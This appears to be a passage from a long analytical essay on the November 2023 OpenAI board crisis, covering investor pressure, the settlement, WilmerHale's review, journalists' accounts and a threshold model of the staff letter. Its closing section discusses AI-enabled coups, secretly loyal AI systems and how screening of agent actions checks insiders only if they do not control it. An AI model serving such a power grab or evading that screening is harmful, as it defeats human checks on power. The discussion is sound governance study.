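Nadella was worried about such a company, so the availability of venture money may have encouraged Microsoft's job offer. Beltran points out that once Nadella announced the offer, the firms could no longer count on funding Altman elsewhere. His return to OpenAI then became their best hope.

### How far investors acted on their own

The investors and Microsoft wanted the same immediate result, but their interests differed. Microsoft could accept Altman's return or hire his team, whereas the venture firms would lose heavily if he went to Microsoft. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Tiger Global also had holdings to protect, and Microsoft had a large claim on OpenAI's future profits, so Stern is wrong to call Thrive the only significant outside investor with an incentive to want Altman back. Stern's claim that the other investors were "in a holding pattern" is more plausible,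 because there is little evidence that they did much beyond talking to Altman and one another.

In practice the investors worked through other people. Slashdot's *OpenAI Investors Plot Last-Minute Push With Microsoft To Reinstate Sam Altman* summarises a Forbes report that the venture firms had discussed working with Microsoft and senior employees. Chang and colleagues describe a joint effort by executives and investors, in which Nadella led the talks with the board. The executives already wanted Altman back, Nadella had his own reasons to help, and nothing suggests that investors had to persuade either of them.

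The effect of investor pressure is easiest to separate from other pressures on Saturday, when the board reportedly agreed in principle to resign. Investors were already pressing for Altman's return, and neither the employee letter nor Microsoft's public offer had come out yet. But three senior researchers had quit by then, and the directors were also hearing from OpenAI's own managers. Nobody has published a message or call in which an investor changed a director's mind. After Monday's events, The Irish Times reported that employees and investors had both failed to make the directors resign.

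Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later told California's attorney general that pressure from the for-profit side, "including investors", had reportedly overturned the dismissal. Its main examples, Microsoft's job offer and the employees' threat to resign, are well documented but are weak support for a claim about the venture firms.

The firms' most plausible separate influence was on Altman, who was willing to walk away on Sunday but accepted a board he disliked on Tuesday. Kushner worked on the crisis throughout and had strong reason to encourage him to return. Kushner's advice is unknown, and Altman also had the staff and his own years at the company to consider.

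Investors later obtained the kind of contractual leverage they had lacked in 2023. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit business. Investors may have wanted the conversion mainly to get shares without a cap on profits.

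## The settlement, the law firm's review and later investigations by journalists

On Tuesday 21 November, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had enough votes to keep Altman out. Adding new directors required three of the board's four votes. Sutskever had signed a letter asking the whole board to resign and would presumably have voted in favor, so Altman's side needed two more votes. No published account establishes which of the three independent directors conceded first.

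### How the directors came to settle

Bargaining between Altman and the board began with his dismissal. According to a press account quoted in thezvi's post *OpenAI leaks confirm the story*, the directors urged Altman to support an interim chief executive, he assured them he would, and within hours he was fighting the board. thezvi treats this as a broken promise. A reader replied that Altman got on so well with the interim chief executive that the directors replaced her for being on his side.

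By Sunday, Altman was reportedly demanding that the directors resign and absolve him of wrongdoing (VentureBeat, *OpenAI board names Emmett Shear interim CEO as Altman reinstatement attempt fails*). People who spoke to Bloomberg said the directors had been ready to agree to resign on Saturday but refused to absolve him (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Clearing Altman would have meant disowning the only reason they had given for dismissing him, which they still believed.

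*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other OpenAI executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. The directors evidently did neither in time, but the executives stayed and kept pressing them.

D'Angelo seems to have been the directors' main contact with Altman's side. On Sunday night Murati told a board member that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The board member was probably D'Angelo, since Altman texted Murati to ask whether D'Angelo knew. The directors appointed Shear instead. Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, had reportedly turned down the job.

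Shear soon put pressure on the board too. In his first statement, he dismissed speculation that it had removed Altman over a dispute about AI safety, as RTÉ's *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* reports. He also promised to find out what Altman had allegedly done wrong and announced an investigation. Then Bloomberg's sources, quoted in Dexerto's *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI*, said that he too had been "left in the dark" and would not stay unless the board gave him its reasoning in writing.

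The directors must have told Shear something about their reasons, since he ruled out the safety explanation. Perhaps they had spoken only in general terms, and he wanted an account that they could not later change and an investigator could check. If he had left, they would have needed a third replacement for Altman in less than a week.

By Tuesday morning Shear was discussing a new board with the directors, and that evening Altman accepted a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with no seat for himself. What Toner and McCauley said to each other or to D'Angelo that day is not publicly known. Toner's testimony that Microsoft's job offer "changed the calculus" is the most direct evidence of why they settled.

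In thezvi's view, Altman won because he was willing to destroy OpenAI and the directors were not. This fits the outcome, because although Toner had said the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, she did not act on that idea in the end. But it makes Altman sound more indifferent than he was. He testified that he went back because he "cared about the mission and the people" and thought it was the last chance to build an AI lab with OpenAI's mission and structure, according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026).

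If talks failed, Altman could accept Microsoft's offer, while the directors had no comparable alternative. But he preferred OpenAI to Microsoft, so they could still ask for something in return for reinstating him.

### What each side gave up

| Issue | Altman's side had asked for | The directors had wanted | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Altman | Shear | Altman |
| The old directors | All four to resign | A say in who replaced them | D'Angelo stayed and the other three left |
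| Altman and Brockman on the board | Reinstatement, possibly including their seats | Both off the board | No seats at first |
| Altman's conduct | A statement clearing him | No such statement | An inquiry |

Altman made significant concessions even though almost the whole staff supported him. He had insisted several times that everyone who voted against him must leave the board, but D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman also agreed to an investigation of his own conduct. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board.

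The directors who resigned had refused to clear Altman, but they left their successors to decide who would investigate him, what the investigation would cover and how much the public would learn. They could have tried to settle those points while they still had votes to bargain with. No known term of the agreement required the new board to publish anything.

Sutskever lost his board seat even though he had changed sides. When OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November, Altman wrote of Sutskever that the company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI", as Fortune (2023) reports.

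At the time, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* described the result as "a barely modified status quo" but warned that the new board and the investigation could still spoil the outcome for Altman. Some employees worried about the new board for a different reason. Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of AGI, testified at the Musk trial that the choice of replacements for the two departing independent directors had concerned her, according to Piedmont Exedra.

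In court, the two sides described the settlement differently. Altman said he had returned at the board's invitation. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed him on his conditions, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt then had Altman clarify that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors, as California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports. These accounts can all be true, because a board can invite someone back on terms it has little power to refuse. On a podcast played or quoted at the trial, Altman had said that the board could legally fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure".

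### WilmerHale's three months

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee the inquiry. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that they had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. D'Angelo, the only director remaining from the old majority, was not on the committee. There was good reason to leave him out because he was an obvious witness, but his absence meant that nobody who had voted to dismiss Altman oversaw the investigation of him.

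The committee's independence is hard to judge. In his deposition, Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under a deal that Altman proposed. They also knew that a finding against him could restart the crisis, with the same employees threatening to leave, which would have put pressure even on directors with no loyalty to him.

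WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024. According to OpenAI, the firm conducted "dozens" of interviews, including with former directors, executives and advisers to the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm checked far more than the directors had before the vote. OpenAI has not given the exact number of interviews or a full list of interviewees.

In its published summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" when it removed Altman. It found that the directors had believed his removal would ease the company's management problems and had not expected it to destabilise OpenAI. But it criticised them for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever also later testified that the process was rushed.

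The firm also concluded that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. The announcement mentioned a "deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with the finding that there was no full inquiry. Most likely, the directors deliberated among themselves for weeks but investigated very little.

OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes Taylor as telling reporters on a call that the review had found his predecessors "acted in good faith", a phrase missing from the published summary. He also described a breakdown of trust with "Sam and Greg", although the corresponding passage of the summary names only Altman.

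### What "did not mandate removal" means

WilmerHale's best-known conclusion is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taken literally, this means that the directors did not have to dismiss him. Together with the finding about their discretion, it implies that they could either fire him or keep him. A board could reach the same conclusion about a chief executive who had misled it several times, if it thought the lapses were tolerable.

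The phrase therefore contradicts the strongest case against Altman, such as thezvi's argument that, if the reported facts are true, the directors had a duty to fire him. It is consistent with a weaker case, that he had been dishonest enough to justify firing him. WilmerHale did not publicly find that he had been candid. Its approval of the November announcement doesn't establish that he hadn't been, because a firm can confirm that directors accurately stated their reasons without agreeing with them.

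According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had not acted out of worry about unsafe products, overly fast development, the company's finances or anything it had told investors, customers or partners. This finding concerns the directors' motives and does not establish that Altman reported the safety reviews of GPT-4 correctly. McCauley later agreed under oath that Altman's statements about those reviews had contributed to the decision. Both can be true if the directors were troubled by his honesty rather than the danger of the model.

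OpenAI presented the result as an endorsement. It announced "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. Taylor said that "we have unanimously concluded" that they were the right leaders. If "we" meant the board at the time, it included D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman four months earlier. He may have changed his mind about Altman or thought that a second attempt to remove him would go no better.

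OpenAI also adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees. These measures closely match some of the old directors' complaints. For example, the Startup Fund had posed a conflict of interest, and Murati and Sutskever had needed to approach directors privately. OpenAI accepted that its oversight needed repair but did not say whether Altman had exploited its weaknesses.

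### The missing report

OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted their report that day, but OpenAI published only its summary. The New Yorker reported two years later that the investigation had produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that directors who joined afterwards had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this.

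OpenAI's announcement does not resolve the dispute. It records that WilmerHale briefed the special committee, which had only two members, "several times". Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined the board on the day the review ended, so they could not have attended those briefings as directors. They may have heard the findings later. Without a document, a director who wanted to examine the evidence would have had to rely on what Taylor, Summers or the lawyers chose to tell them.

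There were legitimate reasons to keep the details private. Witnesses may have spoken more freely because they expected confidentiality, and a published report could have been used in lawsuits against the company. These reasons justify not publishing a report more than they justify not writing one for the board. The old directors had lost the staff's trust partly by giving a conclusion without examples. The new board also gave no examples when it found in Altman's favour, but it did not face the same backlash because the staff liked its conclusion.

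Toner renewed her criticism in a May 2024 interview, which Fortune described as her first extensive remarks since the crisis. Taylor replied that the company was disappointed to see her revisit these issues, and cited WilmerHale's findings about safety and finances. This was a weak answer to her allegation that Altman had withheld information from the board. The published summary of WilmerHale's review neither confirms nor rejects any of her examples.

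### Three journalistic investigations

Because so little of WilmerHale's review is public, most of the detailed account comes from journalists. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published a biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, in 2025; her newspaper had run an extract about the dismissal that March. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, came out the same year. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation in The New Yorker in April 2026.

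| Investigation | Sourcing | Main contribution on the loss of support |
|---|---|---|
| Hagey | More than 250 interviews, including hours with Altman | The directors depended on Murati but felt unable to reveal her role |
| Hao | More than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees | The directors planned the dismissal but had no adequate explanation ready |
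| Farrow and Marantz | More than 100 people, unpublished memos and over 200 pages of other documents | Altman and his allies organised a campaign for his return |

Hagey's total comes from Linden Tree Books' *The Optimist*, Hao's from 中国企业家杂志, and Farrow's description of his own sources from IBTimes UK. The totals overstate the reporting on the five days, because Hagey's interviews covered Altman's whole life, including his family and teachers, and Hao's covered the company's history. Only a few dozen people can have had firsthand knowledge of the negotiations, and the three investigations probably relied on some of the same people, so where their accounts agree, they may all come from one person.

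Hagey's extract drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Two of the extract's sentences can be checked against Sutskever's sworn testimony, because OpenAI's lawyer read them to him. He confirmed the one about waiting for the right board but corrected the one about expecting employees to cheer, saying he had expected them to be indifferent. He also said that he had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had.

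The correction matters little to the explanation of the crisis, since Sutskever badly misjudged the staff in both versions. It does show that this kind of reporting is weakest on what people were thinking. Hagey's source could have seen that Sutskever was surprised, but could only guess what he had expected unless he had said so. Hagey's reporting on documented conduct has held up better. For example, Futurism reports that Murati has since confirmed the GPT-4 Turbo charge under oath. thezvi presumes that Murati was also one of Hagey's sources, though he says he has no inside knowledge. If he is right, her testimony confirms that Hagey reported her account accurately, but it is not a second source for the claim.

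In Hao's account, as 中国企业家杂志 relays it, the directors considered milder options. Toner suggested setting Altman specific goals and assessing him after 12 months. Sutskever thought Altman would meet the goals but the management problems would remain. The directors also discussed removing only Brockman from the board. This supports Toner's claim that they deliberated at length, so Sutskever's word "rushed" more plausibly describes the last few days than the whole process.

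Hao also reports that Altman had quoted a director as wanting Toner gone, and that Sutskever asked the director about this. She answered that she had not read Toner's paper and had only advised Altman to talk to Toner. Sutskever therefore checked at least one story with the person concerned, but he did not do so for many of the claims in his memo.

The book is most useful on Murati. It says the directors told her of the decision by video on Thursday evening, and that she accepted the job and said she was confident she could explain the change to Microsoft and the other executives. This account, like her texts to Altman, counts against the claim that the directors never told her why. It is also hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony that Murati would not serve unless the board legitimised its decision, and with Scott's impression on Friday that she sounded "run over by a truck". She may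 have been confident on Thursday and changed her mind once she had to face people.

She had to do so about two hours after the announcement, at a meeting of the whole staff. On stage with Sutskever, Murati read out an employee's question asking whether a specific incident had led to the dismissal, and he replied that he could not disclose details. The two of them had assembled much of the evidence, but neither told the staff about it.

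Farrow and Marantz of The New Yorker were more interested in Altman's character than in the board's tactics. Their interviewer in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* says they see the dismissal as a key to understanding him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

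Later investigations by journalists mainly added details of what happened that weekend at Altman's house in San Francisco. He gathered lawyers and former staff there, along with the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Lehane encouraged him to use social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. McCauley's testimony about phone calls to employees suggests the same kind of effort, though her account was secondhand.

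A campaign like this helps explain why Altman's version spread so quickly in the press. It does less to explain why the first researchers resigned or threatened to resign on Friday, before Lehane and Chesky could have had much effect.

The New Yorker also reported that Altman told Murati his team was looking for damaging information about her and others responsible for his removal. Altman has said he does not remember saying this. If he did, she had reason to fear opposing him, but her texts to him on Sunday read like those of a willing ally.

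## Which causes were necessary: the order of events and a model of side-switching

People usually cite four causes of Altman's return: the directors' silence about their reasons, the employee letter, Microsoft's job offer and pressure from investors. All four pushed in the same direction, so the outcome alone doesn't show which were necessary. To test each one, we can remove it, leave everything before it the same, and ask whether the majority would have held, meaning that Altman stayed out and OpenAI went on working as a company. The directors could keep Altman out by themselves, since they never lost a vote, but they needed other people to keep the company working.

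### The four causes in order of time

The order of events can rule out causes that came after a person changed sides, but it cannot prove that an earlier event had any effect. In the table, entries marked "inferred" are judgements about influence, and the rest are based on a dated message, testimony or a press report.

| Who switched, and when | Silence about reasons | Employee letter | Microsoft's offer | Investors |
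|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three researchers, Friday night | Earlier; contributed (inferred) | Later | Later | Already phoning managers; no effect (inferred) |
| Microsoft, by Saturday | Nadella complained of it | Later | Its own decision | Reportedly in contact; minor (inferred) |
| Murati, Lightcap and Kwon, by Sunday | Murati pressed for a fuller account | A draft may have existed; minor (inferred) | Still private; minor (inferred) | Lightcap in constant touch with Kushner; minor (inferred) |
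| Sutskever, early Monday | Knew the reasons; mattered only through the staff's anger (inferred) | Signed it overnight | Public hours before his post; contributed (inferred) | Nothing documented |
| Most staff, Sunday night to Monday evening | Complained of it in the letter | Later signers could see earlier names; contributed (inferred) | Cited it in the letter | Share sale at risk; contributed (inferred) |
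| Shear, by Tuesday | Reportedly threatened to leave over it | Earlier; contributed (inferred) | Earlier; contributed (inferred) | Nothing documented |
| Independent directors, Tuesday night | Their own decision | Earlier; contributed (inferred) | Toner testified that it mattered | Nothing documented |

Of the four causes, the board's silence is the most likely to have been necessary. It began with the announcement, and Nadella, Murati, the staff and Shear all objected to it. If the directors had briefed the senior managers and Nadella on Friday morning, then published what they knew about the GPT-4 approvals and the Startup Fund, Pachocki and his two colleagues would probably still have left, and Altman would have had an answer to each charge. But Murati would have had something to tell the staff, and Nadella, who publicly backed her that day, would have had less reason to start planning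 with Altman on Saturday. With the support of the interim chief executive and OpenAI's main partner, the majority might have survived losing a few dozen researchers.

This is still a guess, because the silence coincided with surprise, haste and the lack of a permanent successor, and the timing of events isn't enough to separate their effects.

By the time the employee letter became public, the first researchers, Microsoft and the senior managers had all switched sides. The letter itself was replaceable, because researchers had been telling Altman and Brockman since Friday that they would resign, and the executives could have passed on that threat without a list of names. The staff's willingness to leave probably was necessary, because the directors could not have kept OpenAI running without most of its employees. The signatures made that willingness much harder to dismiss as exaggeration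 by a few managers.

Microsoft's offer is harder to judge, but it was probably necessary for a settlement by Tuesday, though not for the loss of the staff's support. If Nadella had announced on Sunday night that he would work with Shear and hire nobody, the staff would have been just as angry, and other companies would have made offers. But those companies did not have Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, so the team would probably have split up, and some employees would have stayed. Toner could still have thought that a collapse might at least slow the race towards AGI. The directors might well have kept Altman out for another week, or for good, while running a much smaller company.

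No documented switch depended on the investors' lobbying, and without it the outcome would most likely have been the same. At most, the prospect of venture money for a new company under Altman may have encouraged Nadella's offer. Employees would have worried about the money they stood to lose in the share sale even if no investor had lobbied.

Murati's switch is more likely to have been necessary than either the letter or the investors. She had firsthand evidence against Altman, the staff trusted her, and the directors had chosen her to run the company. If she had vouched for the decision on Friday, the managers and Nadella would have faced a harder choice. But she was reacting to the directors' silence and to the staff, so her switch was partly an effect of the causes in the table.

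If the directors had agreed in principle to resign by Saturday, as the press reported, they were close to giving up before the letter or the public job offer existed. By Tuesday they had also lost Sutskever and nearly all the staff, yet they settled on terms better for them than those Altman had demanded at the weekend. Altman had reduced his demands, so Monday's pressure on the board cannot fully explain Tuesday's settlement.

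### A model of the letter

Once some people switch, their example gives others a reason to follow. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) is the standard analysis of this process. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. This is the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Given everyone's thresholds, one can calculate how many people will have joined when the process stops.

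The thresholds in this example are invented. A protest letter circulates at a company with 770 employees. Twenty people will sign whatever anyone else does. Forty will sign once they see 20 names, 60 more once they see 50, and 30 more once they see 100. That makes 150 signatures. The next 200 people each want to see 160 names first, so nobody else signs. The protest stalls at 19% of the staff, and a determined board could probably wait it out.

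Suppose that ten of those 200 people become slightly bolder and will sign once there are 150 names. They sign, the total reaches 160, and the other 190 follow.

| Names needed before signing | Employees, at first | Running total | Employees, after the change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| 100 | 30 | 150 | 30 | 150 |
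| 150 | 0 | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| 160 | 200 | 150 (stalled) | 190 | 350 |
| 300 | 250 | 150 | 250 | 600 |
| 500 | 147 | 150 | 147 | 747 |
| Would never sign | 23 | 150 | 23 | 747 |

In the model, 97% of the staff sign the letter instead of 19% because ten people each need ten fewer names before signing. The average threshold among the 747 signers falls by only about 0.13 names, too little for a survey of staff opinion to detect. Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in a protest to how that interest is distributed, and this example shows why the distribution matters. Sutskever expected employees not to feel strongly about the dismissal. In this model, he could have been right about most of them, and nearly all of them could still have signed.

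Each of three events in November 2023 could have made people bolder in this way. One was the board's silence. An employee with doubts about Altman might have been willing to protest alongside fewer colleagues because the directors had published no evidence to support their decision.

A senior manager's public switch influences other employees more than an ordinary employee's signature does. *Threshold models of social influence* (2009), a handbook chapter, gives two reasons why people join a collective action: they want to be associated with the cause, and they take other people's participation as a sign that it will succeed. An engineer who saw the interim chief executive's name on the letter could conclude that the protest had a good chance of succeeding and that the next management would approve of it.

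The promise of a job at Microsoft reduced the cost of failure, above all for the early signers, who took the most risk.

The model also shows that whether one cause was necessary depends on how far the others lowered the thresholds. Suppose the silence lowered the ten people's thresholds by four names, Murati's switch by three and the job offer by three. Together they bring the thresholds down from 160 to 150, and the protest spreads. If any one of them were missing, the protest would stall, so all three were necessary. But if each lowered the thresholds by ten names on its own, any one would have been enough and none was necessary. The letter ends with 747 names in both cases, so we cannot tell from the final count which case describes OpenAI.

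### What the model leaves out

Employees in the example have fixed thresholds, see an accurate running total and never withdraw their signatures. Real people talk to their friends, hear rumours and care who has signed as well as how many. The model also covers only one group deciding whether to sign a letter. It does not cover Nadella's decision to text Altman on Saturday morning, which did not depend on the number of signatures, or the independent directors' choice between settlements.

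There may have been no cascade among the staff. If 747 people were each angry enough to sign regardless of what others did, the result would look the same. The reported signing times do little to distinguish the two explanations. Employees signed at an average of more than 80 an hour overnight, then at roughly 30 an hour between 6 am and early afternoon on Monday. Signing would slow under either explanation as fewer people were left to sign, and independent signing would slow especially if some employees were asleep when the letter began circulating.

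The edit history of the shared document, if it survives, would be better evidence. If signatures came slowly at first and then in a burst after a well-known name appeared, that would favour a cascade. But the letter is a single case, and estimating how far a job offer moves people's thresholds would take many protests, some with an offer and some without. A threshold model can also fit any result after the fact, because some list of thresholds will always produce it.

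### Bad execution, bad structure or a weak case

Lawyers and governance researchers have mostly blamed the way the directors acted. After the trial, Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that witnesses had blamed bad legal advice but that experts thought poor governance was a more likely cause. Evan Epstein, who directs the Center for Business Law at UC Law San Francisco, told Fortune (2023) during the crisis that people in Silicon Valley "don't tend to focus on governance", although bad governance "can destroy a company". Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, writes in *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* that a board without a broad range of experience can damage its relations with employees and investors. It also warns that OpenAI was too unusual for its troubles to teach other companies very much.

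Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, emphasise that the decision put hundreds of skilled employees, billions of dollars in value and critical knowledge at risk. They attribute the firing to the three independent directors, but three votes out of six were not enough. By leaving out Sutskever, they also leave out the majority's loss of one of its own members. The blogger thezvi takes a similar view of the execution, though he thinks the directors were right to fire Altman.

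The best reply is that Sutskever and Murati, who knew the most about the case, switched anyway. If the evidence did not keep them on the board's side, a shorter version probably would not have kept an engineer who admired Altman. But both said they acted to stop the company from falling apart, and it was falling apart partly because the board had given the staff no reasons for the firing. A better explanation on Friday might have calmed the staff and so kept Sutskever and Murati on the board's side.

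Other writers blame OpenAI's structure. In a piece carried by Tufts University's Digital Planet, a management scholar argues that combining a nonprofit with a business fuelled the crisis. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, argues that the employees' protest might have meant more if they had not stood to profit from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, and that investors had similar incentives. On this view, the nonprofit had no way to make staff and capital stay, even though it could bind its directors to a mission.

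INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, adds that in a start-up like OpenAI the same people act as founders, directors and managers. This describes Sutskever's difficulty well, because he was a director who could dismiss a chief executive he considered dishonest, but also a founder who still worked at the company and would not let it be destroyed over the dismissal.

OpenAI's structure alone does not explain the timing, because it was the same on Friday, when Nadella backed Murati, as on Saturday, when he began planning with Altman. Digital Planet's own comparisons also suggest that the legal form matters less than who works inside it. BRAC, a development organisation founded in Bangladesh in 1972, is also a nonprofit that owns businesses. Anthropic has a corporate board and a separate long-term benefit trust, but that arrangement does not oblige its researchers to stay either.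 OpenAI's structure was fragile because a rich partner was willing to hire a few hundred of its people immediately.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) leaves open whether destroying a company can be consistent with its board's mission. If it can, the structure gave the directors a real power to destroy the company, and they chose not to use it. Otherwise, they had much less power over Altman than the bylaws suggested, because he could make his removal ruinous.

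A less sympathetic reading is that the directors lost because their case against Altman was weak. Nadella's talk of jealousies fits this reading. Legal60's *Lessons From OpenAI* also offers some support for it, repeating WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety did not prompt the dismissal.

The weakness of the board's case cannot directly explain the staff's revolt, because the employees never saw the case. The two insiders who had seen most of it changed sides without withdrawing it. A better explanation is that the weakness of the case caused the board's silence. The directors could have reported one plain act of fraud in a sentence, but they had a long list of smaller incidents, which Altman could have disputed one by one. That made the case hard to present, which is a weakness in a public dispute but does not make the case false.

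The order of events best fits the view that the directors lost support because of how they carried out the removal. Their mistakes over one weekend did so much damage because, under OpenAI's structure, they had no loyal managers or replacement workforce to rely on.

### Could insiders seize power this way?

Some researchers worry that a small group inside an AI company could take control of it and use its systems to gain power far beyond the company. The events of November 2023 offer some reassurance. Four directors kept their plan to remove Altman secret until it took effect, but it failed within five days because managers, engineers and Microsoft would not cooperate. Anyone plotting to take over such a company would have needed cooperation from many of the same people.

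But the directors were using authority that the bylaws gave them, not seizing power, and they announced the dismissal publicly within an hour of telling Altman. The staff revolt then protected the chief executive, who is usually the insider best placed to attempt a takeover, from the people whose job was to supervise him. Employees who can stop a leader they distrust may do little to restrain a popular one who has made them rich.

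Protesting against a chief executive would also be more dangerous than against part-time directors, because he could fire the first signers and Microsoft might not offer them jobs. Small differences in how many names people want to see before signing can also determine whether a protest grows. If the 40 people in the example who wanted to see 20 names had wanted 21, the protest would have ended with the original 20.

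*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove even this check. People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and those others could refuse. A leader whose AI systems can do the same work no longer has to persuade them. The paper also warns that the heads of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, or restrict the most powerful capabilities to a small group. Tom Davidson, who researches the subject at the Forethought Institute, discussed the paper in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

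About 23 OpenAI employees did not sign the letter. The other 747 mattered because the company could not have run with 23 people in 2023. If AI had made 23 people enough, the directors could have carried on without the rest, provided they still had computers. AI would then have helped a lawful board against a popular chief executive. But it helps whoever controls the systems, and in most companies the chief executive is much closer to those controls than the directors are.

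Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on the use of AI in AI research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and collaborated with people on more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured. 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* explains that "leads" means a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. It puts the share Claude led at under 1% in February, while Reuters puts it at 1% in March. By either account, the share rose to about a quarter within half a year.

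Research also involves deciding what to try next, and AI is improving at that. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

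A laboratory where AI leads a quarter of the research would still be in serious trouble if nearly all its staff walked out, because it would need people to give the instructions and check the results. But the share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to how many of those people a company could lose. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and if a small number of supervisors can direct them, a leader has fewer people to win over. Even if AI replaced the staff, a company that rents its computers would still depend on the owner of the data centres, as OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

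Supervision of the agents could also act as a check. Anthropic screens every action its agents take, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Such screening would hinder a takeover only if the plotters did not control it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal systems and data. These evaluators would be harder to replace with obedient software because the chief executive does not employ them, though the company still grants their access.

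Outsiders have few other ways to follow these changes. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report with Helen Toner among its lead authors, found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Employees would notice much sooner than the public if their company no longer needed them, but by then threatening to resign might have little effect.
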